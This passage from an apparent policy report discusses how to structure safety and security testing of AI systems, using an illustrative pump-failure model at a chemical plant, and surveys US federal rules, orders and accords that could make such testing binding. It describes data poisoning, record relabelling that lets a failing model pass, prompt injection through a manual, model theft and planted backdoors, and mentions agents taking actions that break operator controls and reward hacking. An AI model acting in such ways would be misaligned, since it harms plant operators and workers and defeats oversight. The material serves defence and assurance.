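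Inaccurate replay records could let a failing model pass the test, a risk that is easy to overlook. Suppose 100 pumps broke down during that year and the model would have warned of 86 of them, well short of the target. If the contractor had relabelled ten of the missed breakdowns as normal, the records would show only 90 breakdowns, and the model would pass with an apparent detection rate of 95.6%. The plant should keep its replay records where contractors cannot edit them and check the records against receipts before the test.

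To combine the safety and security claims in one number, an engineer would need to know the chance that an attack has taken place, and nobody at the plant knows whether it is 1% or 10%. If the model misses 5% of breakdowns normally and all of them after an attack, a 1% chance of an attack gives an overall miss rate of 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 6%. A 10% chance gives 14.5%.

Stating the security claim as a condition would be more honest. The 95% figure holds if nobody has tampered with the data. If a contractor has edited up to 1% of the training records, the poisoning tests suggest that the warning rate falls by at most two percentage points, to 93%. A plant that needs 95% even after such an attack should therefore require 97% in the ordinary safety test. The plant has no evidence about larger edits. The three most dangerous pumps would need a separate calculation.

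Independent measurements can support both the safety and security claims. Control Global's *Control system cyber incidents* describes a study of feed pumps at a metals refinery, where researchers took raw signals directly from the sensor wires. The operators' displays showed normal performance, but the raw signals revealed misconfigured valves, failed sensors and pumps that were running badly. Comparing the two sets of readings might also show that someone had altered the data before it reached the display. This is a trade column's account of one site, but the pump plant could try the method on its three most dangerous pumps first.

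### What to reopen when a security claim fails

Johnson and colleagues describe two ways security problems undermine a safety estimate. The true risk may be higher than the estimate, or the estimate may become much less certain. If an engineer at the plant finds 200 altered repair records, the model is probably worse than its test suggested. If she finds that forty people shared the database password for six months and nobody kept a log, the records may be fine, but the plant can no longer show that they are. The plant should reopen the safety claim in both cases.

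How much to reopen depends on which statement in the joint argument has failed. The table gives illustrative examples.

| What the security team finds | Safety evidence the plant can no longer use | Evidence that still stands | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the repair records | The warning rate of every model trained on them, and any replay that used them | Tests of the sensors themselves | Restores the last trusted model, corrects the records, retrains and repeats the replay |
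| Someone altered live readings | Every estimate since the tampering began | A replay that used older readings | Inspects the pumps by hand and keeps the false readings out of the next training run |
| The running model is not the tested one | All results for the running model | Results for the tested file | Reinstalls the tested file and reviews what the other model missed |
| Someone raised the warning threshold | The rate at which warnings reach technicians | The model's estimates | Resets the threshold and checks every pump that should have had a work order |
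| Someone copied the weights | Evasion tests that assumed a black-box attacker | The warning rate in normal use | Repeats the evasion tests with a white-box attacker |

The plant also needs to know when the tampering began. If it discovers in September that the contractor started in March, it can't trust any model trained since March, or any decision to postpone an inspection because such a model's output indicated that a pump was healthy. Someone should inspect the three most dangerous pumps on the day of the discovery. If nobody can establish when the tampering started, the plant has to go back to the last version whose records it can verify.

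Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies a possible risk that nobody had anticipated. A failed security claim would often meet the last condition, but a standard should name it explicitly because plant staff may have anticipated the attack and failed to stop it.

The security team may also need to recheck its claims after a safety finding. If the plant started sending the dangerous liquid through a fourth pump, the team would need to repeat its targeted poisoning tests with that pump included.

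### NIST's plan for incident guidance

Some failures could belong in either section. NIST faces a similar problem in its incident response guidance. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of SP 800-61, covers cybersecurity incidents. NIST's planned update would have a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and possibly a Part B on other AI harms.

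Raunak and Cihon (2026) give working definitions of the two categories in *AI Incident Management*, their slides from NIST's May workshop. In a cybersecurity incident, someone without authority compromises or threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, its information or a connected system. Their examples include prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. The other category covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system when nobody has compromised its security. It includes false statements by a chatbot, reward hacking, and criminals' use of a model to help make a bioweapon.

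An attacker might also use AI without attacking the plant's own AI system, for instance by imitating the manager's voice to obtain a password. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, excludes this sort of deception from the working definition of an attack on AI. The plant's general security programme would have to deal with it.

According to MeriTalk, NIST has set no deadlines for its planned guidance. Part B is only a possibility, so the writers of a test standard would be unwise to wait for it.

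### Who should test the disputed cases?

A test standard could put failures that testers can find only by acting as an attacker in the security section, and failures that can happen during honest use in the safety section. This rule is inferred from the difference between the two kinds of test, and some cases need both kinds.

Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* warns against taking unintentional incidents less seriously than attacks. It cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which a flight control system acted on incorrect sensor data, and a 2008 power cut in Florida that affected about three million people. A standard could address this by using the same severity ratings and deadlines in both sections.

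**Misuse by authorised users.** An employee who uses the pump predictions to choose a pump to sabotage may have a valid password and stay within the software's limits. Raunak and Cihon group misuse with malfunctions. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, suggests that misuse becomes a security matter where guardrails exist. He counts it as a security incident when a user gets an answer to a request that the provider has tried to stop its model from answering.

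McGregor's rule is useful for testers because they can try to get past a guardrail. But if a vendor provided no guardrails, testers would have nothing to test. The safety section should therefore decide which foreseeable misuse needs a limit, and the security section should test the limit. At the plant, the safety team might decide that only certain engineers need to see predictions for the three dangerous pumps. The security team would then try to get those predictions with another employee's account.

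Such limits can also prevent accidents. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* reports that the guide recommends controlling access to reduce harm from deliberate and accidental actions. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports that an analyst at the research company Gartner expects at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions to result from breaches of internal policy rather than malicious attacks. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that testers should imitate careless employees as well as hostile ones.

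Prompt injection belongs in the security section because an attacker chooses the words. But an ordinary document can have the same effect. For example, a maintenance assistant might read a supplier's manual that tells technicians to "close all open work orders before starting this procedure", and close them itself. Because no attacker is involved, the safety testers should include ordinary manuals with instructions like this. Both teams could use the same test environment and share their results.

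It is less clear where model extraction belongs in NIST's working categories. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack, but they classify copying a model to make an uncensored version as misuse. The security section should cover both, since the tester would send the same kinds of queries in either case.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, lists data drift, or natural change in the data, as unintentional and data poisoning as intentional. The safety section should cover monitoring for drift, because new pumps, worn sensors and weather changes are much more common than attacks. But it also needs a rule for when to call in the security team.

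Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends documenting in advance what drift looks like and where an attack could be mistaken for normal behaviour. If accuracy declines for every pump of a new type, the cause is probably ordinary, but a decline for only the three dangerous pumps, after one contractor entered most of their records, should go to the security team at once. The plant could also refer any decline that the safety team has not explained within a week.

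National Law Review reports that NIST, NSA and CISA defined an "SI control incident" in October 2026. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and these actions compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. Such actions belong in the safety section because they can occur without an attacker.

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar says that excluding actions caused by an attacker leaves a blind spot, but the security section of a paired standard would cover those actions.

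*US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that security guidance from the United States and four allies lists risks from an agent's own behaviour alongside risks from excessive privileges and poor configuration. The overlap with safety makes sense because the same permissions limit both an attacker and an agent that makes a mistake. The security section could set requirements for the permissions, and the safety section could test what the agent does within them.

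Investigators may not know at first which section applies. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, so incidents may be hard to reproduce. If the assistant closed 40 work orders overnight, the cause could be a manual written to mislead it, a manual that misled it by accident, or the model itself. The security team should lead the investigation until somebody finds the cause, because an attacker may be deleting evidence. Meanwhile, the safety team should decide whether the pumps can keep running.

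The vendor should not decide alone whether an incident was an attack. McGregor notes that companies cooperate on security, while the risk of product liability makes it politically difficult to collect data on accidents. A vendor could therefore have a reason to describe a malfunction as an attack.

### What happens when safety and security measures conflict?

Even with a clear division of work, a measure that helps one team can cause problems for the other. The rules below are suggestions for a standard and do not come from a federal document. If a rule doesn't settle a dispute, the person at the plant who has authority to accept a risk of injury should decide and record the reasons.

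**Fast patches and renewed safety testing.** The NSA advises organisations to install security patches because attackers are using AI to automate each stage of an intrusion, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). In August, the NSA and other agencies warned that attackers had used AI-generated scripts against a series of Siemens industrial controllers. But a patch can change how a system behaves, so safety engineers will want to test it first. If a full safety analysis takes six weeks and a major patch comes out every four weeks, they will never finish analysing the version in use.

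The plant could sort patches by what they might affect. It could install a patch for the login page within a day or two, after an automatic check that the model still gives warnings on saved data from past breakdowns. A patch that could affect the model's inputs, outputs or speed would need fuller safety tests, with a deadline. The plant would block the vulnerable connection during testing. If the tests weren't finished by the deadline, it would either install the patch or stop relying on the system and inspect the pumps by hand.

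The weakness is that engineers may misjudge what a patch affects. For example, an update to a mathematics library might round numbers differently and move some estimates just below the warning threshold, and a short automatic check might miss the change.

When a security team finds an intruder, it often wants to disconnect the affected system, but the plant may need that system to prevent an accident. Saul recommends that organisations decide in advance what they can isolate without stopping production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. CISA and NCSC advise providers to have alternatives ready for critical systems.

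A reasonable rule is that a pump can keep running with the AI system disconnected only if something else, such as a separate vibration alarm or regular inspections, can warn of a dangerous failure. If an inspection takes 20 minutes, checking all 300 pumps takes 100 hours of work, while checking the three most dangerous ones takes an hour. The plant could therefore inspect those three several times a day and shut them down if it ran out of technicians.

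An attacker could exploit this rule by faking an intrusion to stop production. Requiring a second sign of trouble before a shutdown would make that harder, but it would also delay the response to a real attack. Manual inspection may also become less reliable if technicians are out of practice after years of depending on the model.

**Openness and secrecy.** Safety engineers generally value openness because it lets other people find mistakes in their work. Kapusta and colleagues want testers, operators and senior officials to see how claims about a system are justified. However, Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument can give attackers a "clear blueprint" of the system's weaknesses. For example, a public report might reveal that the pump model ignores vibration below a certain frequency.

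The plant could publish its claims, the limits of the system and a summary of the results, and restrict details that would make an attack noticeably easier. An independent assessor should see everything, including the link between each safety claim and the security evidence that supports it. The plant should record its reason for withholding each detail and a date for reviewing the decision.

However, outsiders would have to trust the assessor, and a vendor might label embarrassing results as sensitive. Secrecy can also make a system look stronger than it is. If the safety claim would fail as soon as an attacker learned about the ignored frequency, the threat model should include this weakness and the plant should try to fix it.

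**Logging and privacy.** Investigators need records of what an AI system read, wrote and did. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's workshop recognised these records may contain sensitive information. For example, a technician might mention a colleague's illness in a note that the maintenance assistant reads. CISA and NCSC advise treating logs as sensitive data, since an attacker could learn from or alter them.

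The plant could keep the history of changes to repair records, model versions and permissions for several years, but delete the full text of technicians' conversations with the assistant after 90 days. Two people would have to approve access to that text. If someone reported a possible incident, the plant would suspend deletion after checking with its lawyers that privacy rules allowed this.

The rule works badly when an attack goes unnoticed for a long time. If someone hid an instruction in a manual in March and plant staff found the damage in September, the staff would know which work orders the assistant had closed but might have lost the text that caused it to close them. Longer retention would help, but it would mean keeping six months of everyone else's conversations. Even the change history contains personal data, because it shows which contractor edited each record and when they were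 at work.

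## What would make the requirements binding, and are they worth the cost?

Requirements help only if somebody has to follow them. A technical standard becomes mandatory only when a law, an agency or a contract requires its use.

Who has to comply depends on who runs the system. If the Army ran the chemical plant in the pump example, federal information security rules would apply to the plant, and the vendor would have to accept the Army's contract terms. A private plant would be outside most of those rules, though it might benefit if its vendor also sold to the Army.

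### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The simplest way to make the requirements binding is for an agency to adopt the standard in its own policies. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. If the international committee published NIST's TEVV standard, any agency could cite it, but each would decide separately whether to do so.

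NIST writes Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), and the Secretary of Commerce approves them. Agencies must follow them except in national security systems. FIPS 200, for example, requires agencies to choose controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue but lets them tailor those controls, so an AI overlay would stay optional unless someone with authority over the agency required it.

Before a federal system goes into use, a senior official must issue an authorisation to operate, which means reviewing the system's security and accepting the remaining risk in writing. An official could refuse to sign until the vendor supplied the results of an adaptive attack, and would need no new law to do so. But an official at another agency might accept much weaker evidence for the same product.

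FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, reduces such differences because agencies can reuse one assessment. If it required AI models to be tested by attacking them, a company selling a language model through the cloud could take the test once for many customers. But FedRAMP bases its requirements on SP 800-53, so it would also need the AI-specific detail that NIST has yet to finish. FedRAMP would not cover a pump model running on the plant's own computer.

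Contract clauses can cover that model, and a recent federal policy on another subject shows how. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, issued a memorandum on political neutrality in language models. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* explains that agencies should make compliance a condition of payment and be able to end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reported that the Pentagon sent contract templates to its acquisition leaders in October 2026.

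The same kind of clause could require resistance to data poisoning. A vendor that knowingly lied about its test results to get paid could then owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

Workplace safety law is the most likely way for the requirements to become binding on a private plant. Federal rules require plants with highly hazardous chemicals to inspect and test equipment such as pumps according to generally accepted good engineering practice. If most of the industry followed an AI standard, an inspector might come to treat it as good practice, though that could take many years.

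### What OMB requires

Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 come closest to binding federal rules on testing AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both appear to remain in force, although OMB has since added neutrality requirements for language models.

In M-25-21, OMB sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it to use hazardous chemicals safely, so the pump model would probably qualify at an Army plant.

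An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor its performance and security. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. If the agency cannot see the code or data, it can query the model and study the answers. The agency must stop using a system that fails to meet the minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

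OMB does not require anyone to attack the system. Its list of risk factors includes evasion, but OMB says its definition does not cover every risk and gives the security of training data as an example of what it leaves out. An agency could therefore test the system against altered sensor readings under M-25-21 and leave the security of training data, such as repair records, to the separate authorisation to operate. The official who signs that authorisation may know little about data poisoning, even if they know a lot about passwords.

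M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), offers security testers a better opportunity. It directs agencies to test products before awarding a contract, to the greatest extent practicable. Contracts must also let agencies evaluate a system regularly afterwards. Vendors must allow enough access and time for an independent evaluation, or run the tests themselves under close supervision. The evaluation must use agency-defined data, which the vendor should not be able to see.

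An agency could use these terms to send in a red team. But the evaluation's stated purpose is to show that the system is fit for its use, so replaying ordinary pump breakdowns might satisfy the memorandum. Vought also encourages agencies to require vendors to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. This resembles the restoration requirement in the security section, but it is optional and doesn't mention attacks.

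The purchasing rules apply to solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025. They exclude national security systems, intelligence agencies and common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature. An attacker could use an AI feature in an ordinary word processor to reach an agency's files, so the last exclusion may exempt some systems that need a security test.

### Have agencies followed the rules?

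Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and the early evidence is discouraging. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* describes an audit of five high-impact systems that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no records of data quality tests. Staff said they had checked the data, but an assessor looking for signs of data poisoning would have had little to examine.

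Waivers are another weakness. The Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI directive, as long as the exception is consistent with law and governmentwide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

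A waiver can still make sense if the test itself would endanger people, and OMB allows for this. Under M-25-21, the officer must explain the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. A security standard could copy these conditions but keep details that would help an attacker out of the published summary.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) attributes some of the difficulty to M-25-21's flexible design, which leaves each agency to build its own governance system. An agency with a dozen AI specialists may manage this well, but a small one might have nobody who can tell whether a vendor's attack test was any good.

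### The defence authorisation act

Congress was more specific about attacks in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on AI security and names threats including prompt injection, model extraction, model tampering and attacks through suppliers.

Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for companies that develop or host AI for it, then put those requirements into its contracts. The framework must cover theft, tampering, and supply-chain risks such as data poisoning. Congress wanted the department to match the requirements to the risk and build on existing schemes.

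This is the closest federal law comes to requiring the security section. But it focuses on what contractors should have in place, so the framework would also need the adaptive tests described earlier.

Both sections set deadlines in June 2026, one for the policy and one for a progress report to Congress on the framework. It is unclear how far the department has got. Changes to its purchasing rules normally go through public comment and can be slow. For example, its contractor certification scheme first appeared in January 2020 and did not start to enter contracts under a final rule until November 2025.

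### The June order and the September accord

Two better-known federal initiatives from 2026 are voluntary, and they mostly test something else. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, calls for classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

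These benchmarks measure a model's ability to attack other systems, while a security assurance test measures how vulnerable the model itself is. The pump model would score zero on any hacking benchmark because it only estimates the chance of a breakdown, but a contractor could still poison it. A language model that is very good at hacking might also be very hard to hijack.

A standard could still use the capability result to set the required level of security. A thief who stole the weights of a model that can break into networks would gain that ability, so the developer should protect those weights more heavily. A separate White House memo from June does address protection, directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

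The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The order therefore cannot serve as the legal basis for a general requirement. This limit does not stop an agency from requiring a security test for a product it buys, because the vendor could still release the product to everyone else.

The administration had completed the testing framework by August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. A former CISA official had already complained, in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, that classified benchmarks would keep useful information from defenders. Keeping the test questions secret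 is easier to defend than keeping the rules of the process secret, because developers could train on the questions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that they promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The controls are meant to detect dangerous capabilities and keep models from breaking into other systems. Much of this belongs in a safety section.

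The accord is not legally enforceable, although its text allows that the measures may later become law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with similar provisions on risk management and independent evaluation. The firm also notes that the signatories' plan to meet and set standards may raise antitrust concerns. A public standards process might reduce those concerns, since competitors would not be setting the rules among themselves.

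The table compares the five federal initiatives as of early December 2026.

| Initiative | Who has to comply? | Does it require tests that attack the AI system? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Agencies that use high-impact AI, with exceptions | No, but they must test it before use | Apparently in force, with waivers |
| M-25-22 | Agencies that buy AI, with exceptions | No, but they must secure the right to evaluate it | Apparently in force |
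| Defence authorisation act | The Defense Department, and later its contractors | It depends on the framework | Progress unclear |
| June order | Developers choose whether to take part | No, it covers the model's ability to attack others | Framework complete but unpublished when last reported |
| September accord | Six companies made a voluntary promise | No, but an external auditor checks the controls | Signed |

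### The case against detailed requirements

NIST avoids prescribing methods in its TEVV outline because the field is changing so quickly. TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology executives, praised that approach in its comments. Federal standards can take many years to replace. NIST's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-2, dates from 2001, and its replacement did not come out until 2019. An AI standard that listed approved attacks would be obsolete long before 18 years had passed.

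TechNet wanted more detail than its praise suggests. Like the Chamber of Commerce, it asked NIST to move adversarial testing from the appendix into the main process. It also asked for records of where models and data come from, a library of standard metrics and a scale for rating the severity of flaws. Its members would have to do much of this work, so they seem to object more to fixed procedures than to tests.

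Cost is a stronger objection for small suppliers, because much of the expense of an assessment does not depend on company size. One example is the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information on their networks but does not test AI models. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that a level 2 certification by an outside assessor would cost, over three years, about $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one.

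That is about 0.7% of annual revenue for a small company with revenue of $5 million, and less than 0.001% for a company with revenue of $5 billion. These figures exclude the cost of the security measures, because contractors already had to have them. Level 3 adds new measures, and the department estimated one-off engineering costs of $2.7 million for a small company and $21.1 million for a larger one.

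Binding requirements may lead a small supplier not to bid. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told agencies that requirements for certifications and business history can shut out newcomers, and that he would ask for the reasons behind them (Federal News Network, *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs*, 2026). Having fewer suppliers could also harm security, because a single poisoned update would then reach more plants.

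The third objection is that companies may work towards the certificate and neglect actual threats. In January 2026, OMB gave this reason for withdrawing a policy that required software vendors to attest to secure development practices. Edwards (2026), in *OMB Memo Calls for Risk-Based Approach to Software Security*, reports that agencies may still use the attestation form. OMB has also replaced a detailed mandate on logs because storing so much data was expensive and difficult.

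The logging mandate had mixed results. OMB acknowledged it had improved agencies' basic abilities, according to FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic*. But in 2023 government auditors found that more than a dozen agencies had missed even the basic requirements. If agencies lack the resources to follow a detailed rule, it may achieve less than a modest rule they can follow.

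### Does certification reduce breaches?

There seems to be no evidence yet on whether CMMC certification reduces breaches, since few contracts required it before late 2025. The UK government reports that organisations with its basic certificate, Cyber Essentials, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims, but careful organisations may be more likely to seek a certificate, which could explain some of the difference. The scheme also covers ordinary measures such as software updates and access control, so the figure is weak evidence about protection against attacks on AI models.

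Research on American healthcare organisations gives some support to the third objection. In 2014, Kwon and Johnson found that organisations which invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later, but that outside pressure weakened the effect. This is also a correlation, and regulators may have put the most pressure on organisations that were already struggling.

Without better evidence, a plant can at least calculate how much protection a test must provide to justify its price. The test plan for the pump system calls for four people for 20 days. At an illustrative $2,000 per person per day, the test would cost $160,000. If a successful attack would cost the plant $20 million, an annual test would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.8 percentage points.

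Nobody at the plant knows the true reduction, but a manager could reasonably believe that it would be 0.8 points for a thorough test when forty people share the database password. The plant would also have to pay to fix whatever the testers found. But the $20 million figure might leave out the harm to an injured technician, and a purely financial calculation would give the plant too little reason to prevent it.

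The same test would be hard to justify for an assistant that only summarises meeting notes. If an attack on it caused $100,000 in losses, even a test that prevented every attack would cost more than it saved.

### How could a standard reduce the burden?

Graded levels are the obvious way to handle that difference. OMB already limits its minimum practices to high-impact AI, and TechNet wanted adversarial testing to be a core step only for high-risk systems. Under CMMC, a small company at level 1 assesses itself, at an estimated cost of about $6,000. A low-risk AI system might need only a self-assessment and a set of automated attacks.

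Vendors would then have a reason to claim their products are low-risk. The buyer should therefore set the level, because it knows what would happen if the system failed.

Vendors could reuse evidence too. Suppose half of the work in the pump test concerns the vendor's model and would be the same for every customer. If each of the fifty customers paid for the full test, they would spend $8 million in total. If the vendor tested the shared part once and each plant tested only its own records, sensors and staff, the total would be about $4.1 million.

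A plant that retrains the model on its own records no longer has the model that the vendor tested, so it would have to repeat some of the vendor's tests.

TechNet suggests building on tools that companies already know, such as MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws. An AI version of CVSS would help a small vendor decide what to fix first. But the score would need to account for how the system is used, because the same flaw could be trivial in a meeting assistant and deadly at the plant.

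Scheduled revisions would help the standard keep up as attacks change. The main text could require an adaptive attack by skilled testers with a stated budget, a requirement that should stay valid for years. A separate annex, updated every six months, could list the known attacks that every tester must try. NIST used a similar structure for its current cryptography standard, FIPS 140-3, which leaves many details to separate publications that are easier to revise.

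Frequent updates would add costs, since vendors would have to keep retesting. A certificate could state which edition of the annex the system was tested against and expire after a year. The buyer of a low-risk system might accept an older edition, while the Army plant would insist on the latest.

### Who could assess compliance?

A developer knows its own product best and can assess it cheaply, but it gains from a good result. A buyer's own staff have the opposite incentive but may lack the skill. For dangerous systems, an outside laboratory is probably the best choice, if somebody checks the laboratory.

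This checking is called accreditation, and the United States already has several forms of it for conventional security. NIST's laboratory accreditation programme covers laboratories that test cryptographic modules or evaluate products under Common Criteria. FedRAMP and CMMC each have accredited assessors. These organisations know how to keep records and protect a client's secrets, but their accreditation does not show that they can poison a model or design a prompt injection.

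AI has its own certification scheme under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditors. A certificate shows that the organisation has suitable processes, but a company could earn one while selling a model that fails under an adaptive attack.

State law may create more auditors. Crowell & Moring reports that California passed laws in 2026 setting up a process to validate AI auditors, and that Illinois requires safety audits. The September accord also relies on external auditors. But the federal government does not appear to accredit laboratories that test AI systems by attacking them.

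Even with accreditation, assessors could be scarce. The Defense Department estimated that more than 76,000 companies would need a level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, but fewer than 100 assessment firms were authorised in late 2025. To certify every company once in three years, 100 firms would each have to do about five assessments a week. AI testing could face a worse shortage, because an adaptive attack takes weeks and few people can do one well.

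An accreditation body could test a laboratory's skill directly by giving it a system with hidden weaknesses. It might plant a backdoor in a pump model, poison the records for three pumps and leave one work-order permission too broad, then see what the laboratory finds within a fixed budget. It would have to change the weaknesses each time, because laboratories would soon learn to look for the old ones.
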